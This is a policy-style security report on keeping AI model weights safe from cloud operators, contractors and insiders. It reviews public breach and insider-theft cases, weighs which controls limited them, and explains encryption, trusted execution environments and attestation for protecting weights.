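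Ding's uploads began in the same month as his first call with the head of Rongshu, a Beijing startup that soon offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large AI clusters. One of its documents proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Guards, cameras and badge readers protected Google's buildings. Employees needed an approved device and a second proof of identity to log in, and software monitored and logged some of the data leaving the network. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to people whose jobs involved them. It compared where employees used their badges with where they logged in, and limited network access for staff traveling to China.

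Ding's job got him past most of these security measures. The login checks were meant to keep out strangers, and he had permission to read the documents he took. Only the monitoring of outgoing data could have caught him, and for a year and a half it didn't. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the way Ding copied the material removed labels that the software used to recognize internal documents. Google's systems also logged about six million uploads and downloads a day, which probably made his harder to spot.

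The location check also failed. In December 2023, while Ding was in China looking for investors, he had an intern use his badge at his California office on three days. She testified that he hadn't told her why he was traveling, and that employees often used one another's badges after Google began requiring them to come to the office. The Wire China reported that Google could have seen from his laptop's internet address that he was in China, but did not flag the mismatch.

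Google first became suspicious that month, when its monitoring detected 66 files that Ding had uploaded to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

Google's logs had recorded the earlier uploads, but nobody searched them until around December 29, when someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. The tipster's identity isn't publicly known. Google cut off Ding's network access, looked through his history and found the uploads, more than 19 months after the first one.

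Ding had resigned on December 26 and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. Google cut off his network access some hours before it locked his laptop, and in between he deleted thousands of files from the machine. But Google still had its logs, and the FBI later found the documents in his cloud account. Agents searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific." That is harsh, since Google's monitoring caught the December uploads. But Google closed the case on the suspect's word, which is hard to defend because a search of its own records would have contradicted him.

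In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft will do so. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). An FBI official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* had called the verdict the first conviction for espionage involving AI, but the ruling has made that description out of date.

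The judge's decision depended on timing. The government had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but its evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that by then Ding had developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government." The judge found no sign that Ding meant to give it the secrets.

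On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, though each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000.

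Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the Chinese investment firm that had backed Zhisuan (listed in Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). The government accuses the five of taking part in or supporting the theft of trade secrets. At the trial, though, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone.

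The case is worrying for the safety of model weights because an engineer with legitimate access to the inner workings of an AI data center copied confidential files for almost a year, at a company with far more security staff than most. It is also mildly reassuring, because weights are much larger than the files he took. All 14,000 pages would probably fit on a phone, so an egress limit loose enough for ordinary office work would not have stopped him, but it might well stop someone stealing weights. Google was also lucky that Ding promoted himself on stage, which someone running stolen weights in private would not need to do.

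### Snowden and the reforms that followed

Edward Snowden took a very different kind of secret, for different reasons, but his job was closer to that of an outside operator. Private contractors employed him to administer computers for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. Between August 2012 and May 2013, he removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Newspapers began publishing some of the documents in June 2013.

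The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that month that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he told a conference in New York that it would cut their number by about 90%, mostly by automating their work. Both measures became part of Secure the Net, a program of 40 reforms. In June 2015 the NSA reported to Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

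Congress asked the inspector general to check the reforms. The auditors chose the seven they thought mattered most for controlling people with special access, and visited four sites. A heavily redacted version of their report became public in 2017.

| Reform | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers, with access based on their tasks | Carried out |
| Count the administrators and remove special access from people who didn't need it | Carried out |
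| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly carried out; some server racks were unlocked |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly carried out; it did not cover all high-risk users |
| Use technology to monitor what privileged users do | Not carried out effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not carried out effectively |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not carried out effectively |

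The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found unlocked racks at three of the four sites: NSA Texas, the agency's large data center in Utah, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. The two-person rule was meant to keep anyone from working alone on sensitive equipment. With the racks unlocked, anyone who gets into the room can touch any machine in it, so the rule depends entirely on the second person paying attention.

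A two-person rule for rooms also has limits. It protects against someone who pulls out a disk or plugs in a device, but an administrator who copies files through a login may never need to enter the room. Monitoring privileged users and limiting who could move data out were more relevant to that kind of theft, but both were among the three reforms that the auditors judged ineffective.

The NSA could not establish how many people originally had privileged access or permission to transfer data, so any reduction is hard to prove. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler on the audit, which found that NSA officials had first counted privileged users with a "manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had." The list of people allowed to transfer data had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Wheeler thought that somebody might have destroyed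 the lists deliberately, but the audit gave no explanation, and poor record-keeping could explain both losses.

This may explain why accounts of the audit differ. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had cut the number of its system administrators, while the auditors found that it had identified its privileged users but not reduced their number. Both could be true if the agency took privileged access away from some people but gave it to others, or if many privileged users weren't system administrators. Because of the redactions, we can't tell how close the NSA came to Alexander's 90%.

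The auditors blamed poor planning more than a lack of technology. The NSA had no strategy or detailed plan for finishing the work (Government Executive, 2017). The NSA's managers agreed with all the recommendations, though the auditors considered some of the replies incomplete.

The auditors did not choose the four sites as a statistical sample, so their findings can't show how common unlocked racks were across the agency, and the NSA has had a decade to fix the problems. But three years after one of the most damaging leaks in its history, the agency still hadn't done several of the things it had promised, despite having a large budget and the attention of Congress. An AI developer has good reason to ask an operator for evidence that its controls are working, not just a list of measures the operator has marked as complete.

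### When support workers are the way in

Many companies outsource customer support and password help. Support workers usually have less power than administrators, but there are many of them, their pay is often low, and they spend the day talking to strangers. Such workers had quite different roles in three well-documented disputes and breaches.

**Sitel and Okta.** Okta, the login company whose 2023 breach let an intruder into Cloudflare, had a separate breach in January 2022. The extortion group Lapsus$ took control of a computer used by a support engineer at Sitel, a company that answered some of Okta's customers' questions. As far as anyone has reported, the engineer had not sold anything or taken part in the attack.

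Okta at first warned that the intrusion might have affected up to 366 customers, because Sitel's engineers had opened that many customers' accounts during those five days. In April 2022, after a forensic investigation, it reported that the attacker had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and had viewed two customers' accounts, along with some information in office programs. Okta said the attacker had not managed to change any settings, reset passwords or log in to a customer's account.

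Okta credited the design of its support tool, which followed least privilege. A Sitel engineer could not download customer databases or create and delete users, so neither could somebody using the engineer's computer. This explanation is convincing for those actions but less complete for password resets, because helping customers with resets was part of a support engineer's job. The short duration of the intrusion and Okta's other checks probably mattered there too.

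In January, Okta's security staff spotted a suspicious attempt to change the engineer's account and suspended the account. The engineer's limited rights reduced the harm, but customers heard about the breach only in March, when Lapsus$ published screenshots. Okta acknowledged that it should have moved faster to understand what Sitel's investigators had found. It ended its relationship with Sitel and decided to directly manage the devices that outside support staff use to access its tools.

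**TaskUs and Coinbase.** In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that an attacker had bribed several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect customers' information. The attacker demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of those responsible.

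Coinbase reported to the state of Maine that the breach began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The workers copied names, addresses, partial bank account and Social Security numbers, images of identity documents, and account balances. They could not get passwords or the private keys that control customers' money. The attackers wanted the personal details so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. Coinbase promised to repay customers who had been deceived and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

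Reuters linked part of the breach to TaskUs, a support company with an office in Indore, India. Former employees told Reuters that colleagues had caught a worker photographing her computer screen with a personal phone, and that TaskUs told Coinbase in January 2025. TaskUs confirmed that it had dismissed two people for illegally accessing a client's information. It believed they had been recruited as part of a wider criminal campaign that also hit other companies serving the same client.

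Before Coinbase received the ransom demand on May 11, its monitoring had caught support workers looking at data without a business reason, and the company had fired them. It concluded that these incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the demand arrived. Like Google in Ding's case, Coinbase had detected and dealt with each incident separately, without discovering how much had already been taken.

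Photographing a screen with a phone gets around nearly every technical control on outgoing data, because nothing leaves the network. But it is useless for stealing weights, since copying a two-terabyte model would take 400 million photographs even if each captured 5,000 bytes without an error. Bribery in a data center is dangerous because the worker could instead start a program or lend out a login. At Coinbase, limits on support workers' accounts protected passwords and keys even though the workers were corrupt. A corrupt administrator who can read weight files could sell much more than those workers could.

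Coinbase's workers had access to information worth a great deal to criminals, who can afford bribes that are large relative to a support worker's wages. A state that wanted a leading model could presumably offer far more than ordinary fraudsters.

**Cognizant and Clorox.** The dispute between the cleaning products maker Clorox and the technology services company Cognizant concerns workers who were allegedly deceived. Cognizant ran the service desk that Clorox's employees called when they couldn't log in. In August 2023 attackers got into Clorox's network, and Clorox had to take systems offline and process orders by hand, which led to product shortages.

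Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court in July 2025, claiming about $380 million in damages. Clorox alleges that a criminal phoned the service desk pretending to be an employee, and that Cognizant's staff reset the employee's login without checking who was calling. Clorox says it had given Cognizant a procedure for verifying callers and that the staff ignored it. It also alleges that Cognizant responded badly once the attack was under way.

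Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services," which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the damage on Clorox's "inept" internal defenses.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. If Clorox's account of the calls is right, the service desk let the attacker in. But one employee's login should not be enough to bring down a company's production, so Cognizant's question about what happened next is fair, although Cognizant has an obvious interest in asking it. The complaint gives only Clorox's side, and Clorox chose which transcripts to quote.

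A cluster operator could face the same trick, since its staff also have to help engineers who have lost access. Being able to reset an administrator's login is nearly as dangerous as having the administrator's own rights, yet companies often give that ability to some of their most junior staff. Even an owner who carefully counts the people able to read its weights could easily overlook the staff who can reset those people's passwords.

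### Escorts who couldn't follow the work

Some organizations assign someone to watch workers they can't fully trust. Microsoft did this for years with engineers who helped maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that some of these engineers were in China. The engineers were not allowed to work on the systems directly, so they gave instructions to an American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, who entered the commands for them.

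The systems held sensitive but unclassified military information. The arrangement satisfied a rule about citizenship and clearance because the only person who worked directly on the systems was an authorized American. It provided real supervision only if the escort could understand the commands.

ProPublica reported that many escorts could not tell whether the engineers they supervised were doing anything malicious. Some escorts were veterans with little software engineering experience who were paid not much more than the minimum wage. The engineers were far more skilled. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told the reporters.

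Microsoft at first defended the arrangement, telling ProPublica that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that internal reviews and monitoring also protected the systems. Within days of the article, it announced that engineers in China would no longer provide technical support for the Department of Defense's cloud systems. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and would require an outside audit of the escort program.

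ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had abused the arrangement, so the case tests the control's design, and no known attack shows how it would have performed. Even close supervision can't stop sabotage if the supervisor can't tell it from a repair. The evidence about the design is fairly strong because it comes from people who did the job.

Even an inexpert escort offers some protection. The engineers in China never held the logins, so they couldn't log in later and work unobserved. An escort can refuse to act outside the scheduled job, notice when work takes much longer than expected, and keep a record for an expert to examine later. A technician replacing a power supply in a data hall may need no more supervision than that, since most people can see whether someone is opening the wrong cabinet.

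Work on the management plane is harder to supervise because a harmful command may look like a routine one. A second person who approves these commands must understand them and have time to read them, and paying a qualified engineer to check somebody else's work all day is expensive. Proposals for vetting and escorting workers at AI sites will face the same cost, and operators will be tempted to hire cheaper escorts, as Microsoft's program apparently did. Operators could save money by having experts check each script once and letting escorts run only approved scripts, but this works less well for the unusual faults that lead an operator to call in an outside specialist.

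## Which controls stopped or limited these incidents?

Limiting what providers and their staff could do contained more of these incidents than most other controls, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Blocking outgoing connections has the best independent evidence, but only from one case. Strong login protection looks ineffective in the public cases but very effective in large samples, so public cases alone are an unreliable guide to how well a control works.

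### The cases compared

For each case, the table names the control that seems to have mattered most to the outcome. This choice is a judgment, and several cases could have gone under another control. "Limited reach" means that attackers got in but the control stopped them from going further or cut them off. "Failed" means that attackers got past the control or that it couldn't undo what they had done. The last column gives the source of the evidence about the control.

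| Case | Decisive control | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper | Narrow rights for the provider | Absent | Outside investigators |
| Nobelium and the resellers | Contract requirement for multi-factor login | Failed at up to 14 resellers | Company's own word (Microsoft) |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Revocation of the vendor's access | Limited reach, after about two days | Company's own word; outside investigators confirmed the break-ins |
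| MSP Process | Replacement of stolen secrets | Failed to remove intruders | Outside investigator, through the press |
| SolarWinds | Blocked outgoing connections | Limited reach where customers had them | Outside investigator (CISA) |
| N-able N-central | Patching | Failed to remove intruders already inside | Outside investigators and the company |
| GDS and ST Telemedia | Fast replacement of stolen passwords | Absent for over a year | Outside investigator |
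| Rackspace | Separation of monitoring servers from customers' machines | Apparently limited reach | Company's own word |
| Cloudflare | Access rules and physical security keys | Limited reach | Company's own word |
| Fireworks, second breach | Monitoring | Detected the intruder, too late to protect the data | Company's own word |
| Uber's data, through Fireworks | Uber's own alerts | Failed | Company's own word |
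| NEAR AI | Hardware protection for private requests | Failed to rule out snooping | Company's own word |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring | Detected the intruder | Company's own word |
| Three AI hosts found by Dragos | The hosts' own monitoring | Failed | Outside investigator |
| Linwei Ding at Google | Monitoring of outgoing data | Failed for a year and a half | Court finding on the theft; sworn testimony on the monitoring |
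| Edward Snowden at the NSA | Two-person control for administrators | Absent | Official audit of the later reforms |
| Okta and Sitel | Narrow rights for support staff | Limited reach | Company's own word |
| Coinbase and TaskUs | Narrow rights for support staff | Limited reach | Company's own word, in an official filing |
| Clorox and Cognizant | Identity checks on callers | Failed, according to Clorox | Company's own word, in a lawsuit |

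None of the 19 cases is marked "prevented entry." Controls limited the attackers' reach in six cases, and in all but SolarWinds, the claim that the control worked comes from the company that ran it. Outsiders or a court supplied the evidence for four of the eight cases where controls failed. Companies may know their own successes best, but they also have a reason to say that their defenses contained a breach.

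Microsoft's escort program is missing from the table because nobody has reported that an engineer abused it.

### How common are breaches through other companies?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on data from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from October 2024 to November 2025. Third parties were involved in 48% of them. The figure was 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

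Verizon's "third party" category covers much more than outside operators. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, it includes theft of data that a vendor hosts, attacks through a vendor's connection to its customer, and attacks through a flaw in a vendor's product. A breach would therefore count even if the company ran the flawed product itself and outsourced nothing. Some of the increase may also reflect a general rise in attacks on software flaws, which went from 20% to 31% of initial break-ins over the same year.

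According to Fixed Intel, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that attackers got in through a compromised third party in 17% of the cloud intrusions it investigated in 2025. This narrower figure is closer to what a model owner would want to know, though it covers only clients that called in Mandiant.

*Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims* (Coker, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Kroll found that 69% of the people affected by breaches between June 2025 and June 2026 were victims of a third-party breach. Of those victims, 79% were affected by a breach that traced back to a technology company. Kroll was counting people in breaches it had handled, according to *Breach victims discover their data was held by companies they’ve never heard* (Pogorelec, 2026), so a few enormous cases could dominate the result. We can also learn little about model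 weights from a count of people, because weights belong to one owner. Kroll's more useful finding is that technology companies accounted for only 6% of its cases but 60% of the people affected, which shows how widely a breach can spread from a company that serves many others.

### Narrow rights and separate customers

Among controls on providers' staff, narrow access rights have the strongest support from these cases. They limited the damage both when someone hijacked an honest engineer's computer at Sitel and when support workers at Coinbase took bribes. In both cases, the companies reported that the workers' accounts couldn't reach the most valuable assets.

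Verizon's analysis of a larger sample of third-party breaches supports the same conclusion. TechTarget quotes the analysis, which found that many of the breaches resulted from weak login protection or a "lack of least privilege enforcement for users or service accounts," although at first it seemed that the victims could have done nothing to prevent them.

Restricting a vendor's permissions would have helped least in the ConnectWise incident, because a backup service could still have read every mailbox and file with only the permissions it needed to work. It should not have needed the full administrator role, though. Similarly, a model's owner could stop a company that backs up its checkpoints from creating accounts, but the company could still read the files unless the owner encrypted them first.

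Companies are also slow to correct excessive access rights, even after someone has found them. Half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions that Verizon examined in third parties' cloud accounts were still unfixed after almost eight months.

There is less evidence that separating customers from one another limited these incidents. The attackers got a list of customers' machines from Rackspace's monitoring servers but apparently no way into those machines. This suggests some separation, though Rackspace didn't describe its network that way. Tests of AI clouds by Nanos and colleagues are better evidence of what happens without separation, because one monitoring credential opened every customer's logs. However, nobody reported that an attacker had used this flaw.

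Separating customers also does little good if the provider holds a credential that gives access to every customer's systems. Microsoft keeps each customer's tenant separate, and as far as anyone has reported, that separation held throughout the ConnectWise attack. The attacker used the same credential to log in to each tenant directly.

### Login protection

Multi-factor authentication performed poorly in the incidents in the table. Microsoft required its resellers to use it, yet attackers compromised accounts at up to 14 of them. In the ConnectWise and MSP Process cases, the attackers used application credentials, which multi-factor authentication doesn't cover. Judging only by these cases, a reader might conclude that it was hardly worth the trouble.

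In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft studied multi-factor login on business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of login sessions and confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with multi-factor login and 15,195 without it.

The team couldn't review every account, so it used the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use for things that people underreport, such as drug use. The method takes an accurate count for part of a population and scales it up:

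estimated total = confirmed cases ÷ share of all cases that the confirmed ones represent

From random samples, the team estimated that share at 2.2% to 3.0% for accounts with multi-factor login and 0.18% to 0.26% for those without. This gave about 59,000 compromised accounts with multi-factor login (0.0079% of all accounts in that group) and 7.1 million without it (1.0071%). The reduction in risk is therefore 1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071), or 99.22%.

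The paper also reports that more than 99.99% of the protected accounts stayed secure. By the same estimates, almost 99% of the unprotected accounts did too, so the reduction in risk is the better measure. That reduction wasn't measured in an experiment. Organizations chose whether to turn on multi-factor login, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product.

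A second test handled this problem better by looking only at accounts that attackers had tried to enter. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the team found 7,861 with multi-factor login where attackers had used the password. Multi-factor login stopped 98.6% of those attacks. It failed 1.66% of the time when the code came by text message and just under 1% of the time when it came through Microsoft's app.

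Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Periwinkle Doerfler and colleagues at Google found that login challenges stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Meyer and colleagues' own, because the two studies measured different things. The 76% figure is still the most relevant one for weights, since a state that wanted a model would choose its targets. If about one targeted attack in four succeeds, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who targets four administrators has about a two-in-three chance of compromising at least one.

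Criminals also get around the second login check by phoning help desks or by stealing the tokens that keep a user or program logged in, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Clorox alleges that something like the phone method was used at Cognizant. To counter these methods, the cloud operator can issue physical security keys, which Cloudflare credits with helping to contain its intruder, and can keep help desks from resetting administrators' logins.

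The most common problem may be that multi-factor login isn't in place. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organizations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. Half of the individual gaps were closed within a month, but an attacker needs only one that is still open.

### Outgoing connections

CISA's account of the blocked connections in the SolarWinds attack is the strongest evidence in the table that a control worked, because CISA had no product of its own to defend.

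Blocking outbound connections fails when attackers use ones that the victim permits. In Cloud Hopper, APT10 often took data out through the service providers, over connections that the clients had deliberately allowed. The attackers who broke into N-central customers ran their persistent connections through Cloudflare, which many companies have good reasons to permit. Blocking works best when the list of permitted destinations is short and none of them belongs to a company that the attacker already controls. For an AI cluster, that means treating the outside operator's own connection as a possible route for stolen data.

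### Logs and who reads them

Ericsson traced its intruders to HPE by examining its own network, while HPE was reportedly telling customers that they were unaffected. This incident is the best argument for logs that the customer controls. Pogorelec notes that after a supplier is breached, clients may depend on the supplier's evidence to learn whether their own records were involved. About four in ten of the people Kroll surveyed said that dependence on vendors made it difficult to decide how to respond.

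Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives figures for who notices an intrusion, taken from the targeted attacks that it investigated in 2025.

| How the victim found out | All investigations | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organization | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

The median dwell time across all the investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider raised the alarm, according to longform.social. Some of that gap would exist however good the victims' monitoring was, because victims are most likely to miss the intruders who are well hidden.

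Espionage intrusions lasted a median of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers getting jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted an average of 393 days. Mandiant warned that companies can't tell how such intruders got in if they delete their logs after 90 days, a standard period.

Logs only help if somebody reads them, and Google searched its records of Ding's early uploads only after an outside tip. Uber's alerts missed the intruder using Fireworks' credentials, so the owner also needs a record of each supplier's normal activity to help identify access at unusual times or unusually large downloads.

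### Revocation and patching

ConnectWise's shutdown is the clearest example of revocation, because it cut off the stolen credential for every customer at once. But the attack was much faster than the response. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's researchers as reporting attempts on more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which is fast enough to try every tenant once in less than a minute. The larger tenant count covers attempted sign-ins, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) makes clear, while nearly 1,000 tenants had unauthorized sign-ins.

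The same group's wider campaign suggests how quickly revocation must happen. In several cases, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). Most of the group's targeting failed, but Microsoft found that the group had secured lasting privileged access at "many organizations." If staff have to meet before revoking access, they will often be too late to prevent this.

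Even prompt revocation can fail if the list of credentials is incomplete. Cloudflare quickly revoked a large number of credentials after the Okta breach, but it missed four, and the intruder used them.

Patching has similar limits. N-able's hotfixes did not remove intruders who were already inside. Kutscher reports that attackers exploited new flaws an estimated average of seven days before the patch came out, so even an instant update would often have been too late.

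That average doesn't measure how long attackers go on using a flaw afterward, and many victims are slow to patch. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those under attack in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organization also had 16 such flaws to deal with, compared with 11 a year earlier, so its staff may have been working just as fast on a longer list. Patching protects against most attackers, because most arrive after the first ones, but it is less effective against a state that has the resources to find flaws itself.

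### Second people, background checks and certificates

The table lists two-person control only where it was missing. In the public cases, no second person stopped a theft, though such an event would probably stay private. The NSA's unlocked racks and Microsoft's escorts both suggest that companies and agencies find two-person control easier to announce than to carry out. Support for it comes mainly from the reasoning that a lone thief would have to persuade or deceive somebody else.

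The evidence for background checks is even weaker. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first known upload, and the bribes at Coinbase went to people who already had their jobs. A check at hiring can't detect a decision someone makes later. Snowden had passed the government's vetting for access to classified material.

North Korean IT workers are the best argument for thorough identity checks, because their deception begins with the job application. Such checks should catch some of them before they get any access, and Mandiant's median of 122 days suggests that employers who miss them then take a long time to find out. Insider cases may be increasing. ITRC, an American nonprofit that tracks identity theft, counted 21 cases of insider wrongdoing in the first half of 2026, seven times as many as in all of 2025 (*The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, 2026). It attributed the increase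 to layoffs in the technology industry and recruitment by states. But that means it counted only three cases in 2025, so the increase could largely reflect what companies chose to disclose. Three looks like a severe undercount, since Fixed Intel reports that insiders were behind 14% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant recorded that year.

Certification is the hardest to assess because no public account describes an incident that a certificate stopped. A certificate is only evidence that barriers exist, and its value depends on how closely the assessor looked. The audit of the NSA's reforms and Dragos's tests of AI hosts both found problems that the official assurances had not revealed.

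### How the 2022 advice holds up

In May 2022, seven agencies from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (NCSC, 2022). It asked providers and their customers to do three things immediately: disable unused accounts, enforce multi-factor login on the provider's accounts while watching for unexplained failed logins, and make contracts clear about who is responsible for what.

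Cloudflare's intruder got in with credentials that the company believed were unused. In the MSP Process case, the attackers' logins failed on November 6 and succeeded the next morning, so anyone monitoring failed logins might have had most of a day's warning. Clorox and Cognizant are now in court over how responsibility was divided between them.

The agencies also advised providers not to use the same administrator credentials for several customers. ConnectWise's stolen credential belonged to a program, so it may not have gone against that advice, but it created the danger the agencies wanted to prevent. Their guidance was mainly about accounts that people log in to. The 2026 attacks suggest that programs' credentials need at least as much attention, including a way for customers to restrict or replace them without waiting for the vendor.

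NCSC recommended keeping the most important logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover the median espionage case in Mandiant's figures, but less than half of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. If logs were kept for only six months, the records of Ding's first uploads would have been deleted a year before anyone looked for them. Logs are tiny compared with checkpoints, so an AI developer could keep several years of them at little cost.

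The guidance expressly excludes cloud service providers, the companies most likely to run a model owner's servers. It also focuses on outsiders who break into a provider, and offers much less against a provider's own dishonest employees. Narrow access rights and good logs help against both, but a customer that followed every recommendation would still depend on the provider's judgment about whom to hire.

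### Why public cases mislead

Because a control that keeps attackers out leaves no incident to report, the cases that become public are the ones where the outer defenses failed, and they make those defenses look worse than they are. The Microsoft study estimates that attackers got into about 59,000 accounts despite multi-factor login. The protection had cut the risk by about 99%, but someone who could see only those accounts would see none of its successes. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in the Nobelium case, where more than 120 of the resellers that the group targeted apparently kept it out.

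The public also never learns the details of most breaches. Coker reports that 69% of security leaders in Kroll's survey said their organization had suffered a breach in the previous 12 months. Few of those breaches can have led to a published investigation. Black Kite, a company that rates suppliers' security, describes a "shadow layer" of thousands of unnamed victims in its *2026 Third-Party Breach Report* (2026). It found 136 major third-party incidents in 2025, with 719 named victims and an estimated 26,000 more, according to Smart Industry's *Data breaches escalate to records amid slow disclosure by supply chain companies* (2026). If that estimate is roughly right, only about 3% of the affected companies have been publicly named. Even Verizon, with all its contributors, often lacks the details of a case, which it blames on a "culture of secrecy."

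What becomes public depends on the law and on the attacker's motive. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which compiles official breach notices in the United States, cautions that its records contain only what organizations must report, and that many smaller breaches go unreported. Those notices are mostly about personal information. A model theft might not involve any, so it might not appear in such a collection.

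Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want to be paid. That is why victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases but only 14% of its cases overall. Spies try to stay hidden. The 122-day median for espionage covers only operations that were eventually discovered, so the true figure is probably higher.

Because of these biases, public cases are likely to understate the value of strong logins, prompt patching and other measures that work at the point of entry. They may overstate the value of narrow access rights and network separation, since a company that has admitted a breach will want to talk about whatever contained it. They also provide almost no evidence of how well any control works against a patient thief who wants to copy data secretly, which is the kind of thief a model's owner has most reason to fear.

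## Can weights be kept unreadable to the people who run the machines?

Owners can already keep weights unreadable to an operator's storage staff, and newer hardware can hide them from most administrators who log in to the servers. Chipmakers generally don't promise to hide them from someone who can physically tamper with a machine, which is a problem when the repair staff work for another company. Protection is more developed for finished models that answer users than for models still in training.

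### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Routine encryption protects weight files on disk and as they cross a network, but not while the model is running, because the chip computes on the decrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models privately, judged it too immature for the size and speed of AI models.

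Confidential computing is the usual way to protect weights in use. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory other programs, and even the operating system, can't read. The hardware enforces this isolation and turns off debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside. An administrator who controls the operating system can still stop the program but can't see the weights.

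### How a machine gets the key

The owner encrypts the weights before handing them over, and releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. In the design by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, the process works roughly like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, uploads them to ordinary cloud storage, and puts the key in a key management service, which stores keys and decides who may use them.
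2. A server starts a TEE. Its hardware computes a measurement, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the program in the TEE and the software that started it.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the owner approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.
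5. Only the program in the TEE has the private key, so only that program can recover the weights' key. It decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads the model.

The operator's software carries these messages and the encrypted weights but can't read them. If somebody alters the program, the measurement changes and the key service won't release the key.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An approved program could have a flaw or contain code that sends the weights out. The owner therefore needs to inspect the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. One way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which the owner and the operator each compile the same source code and check that the results are identical. Then neither can add anything without the other noticing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise removing every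 component the program doesn't need, since each one could bring in a flaw from its supplier.

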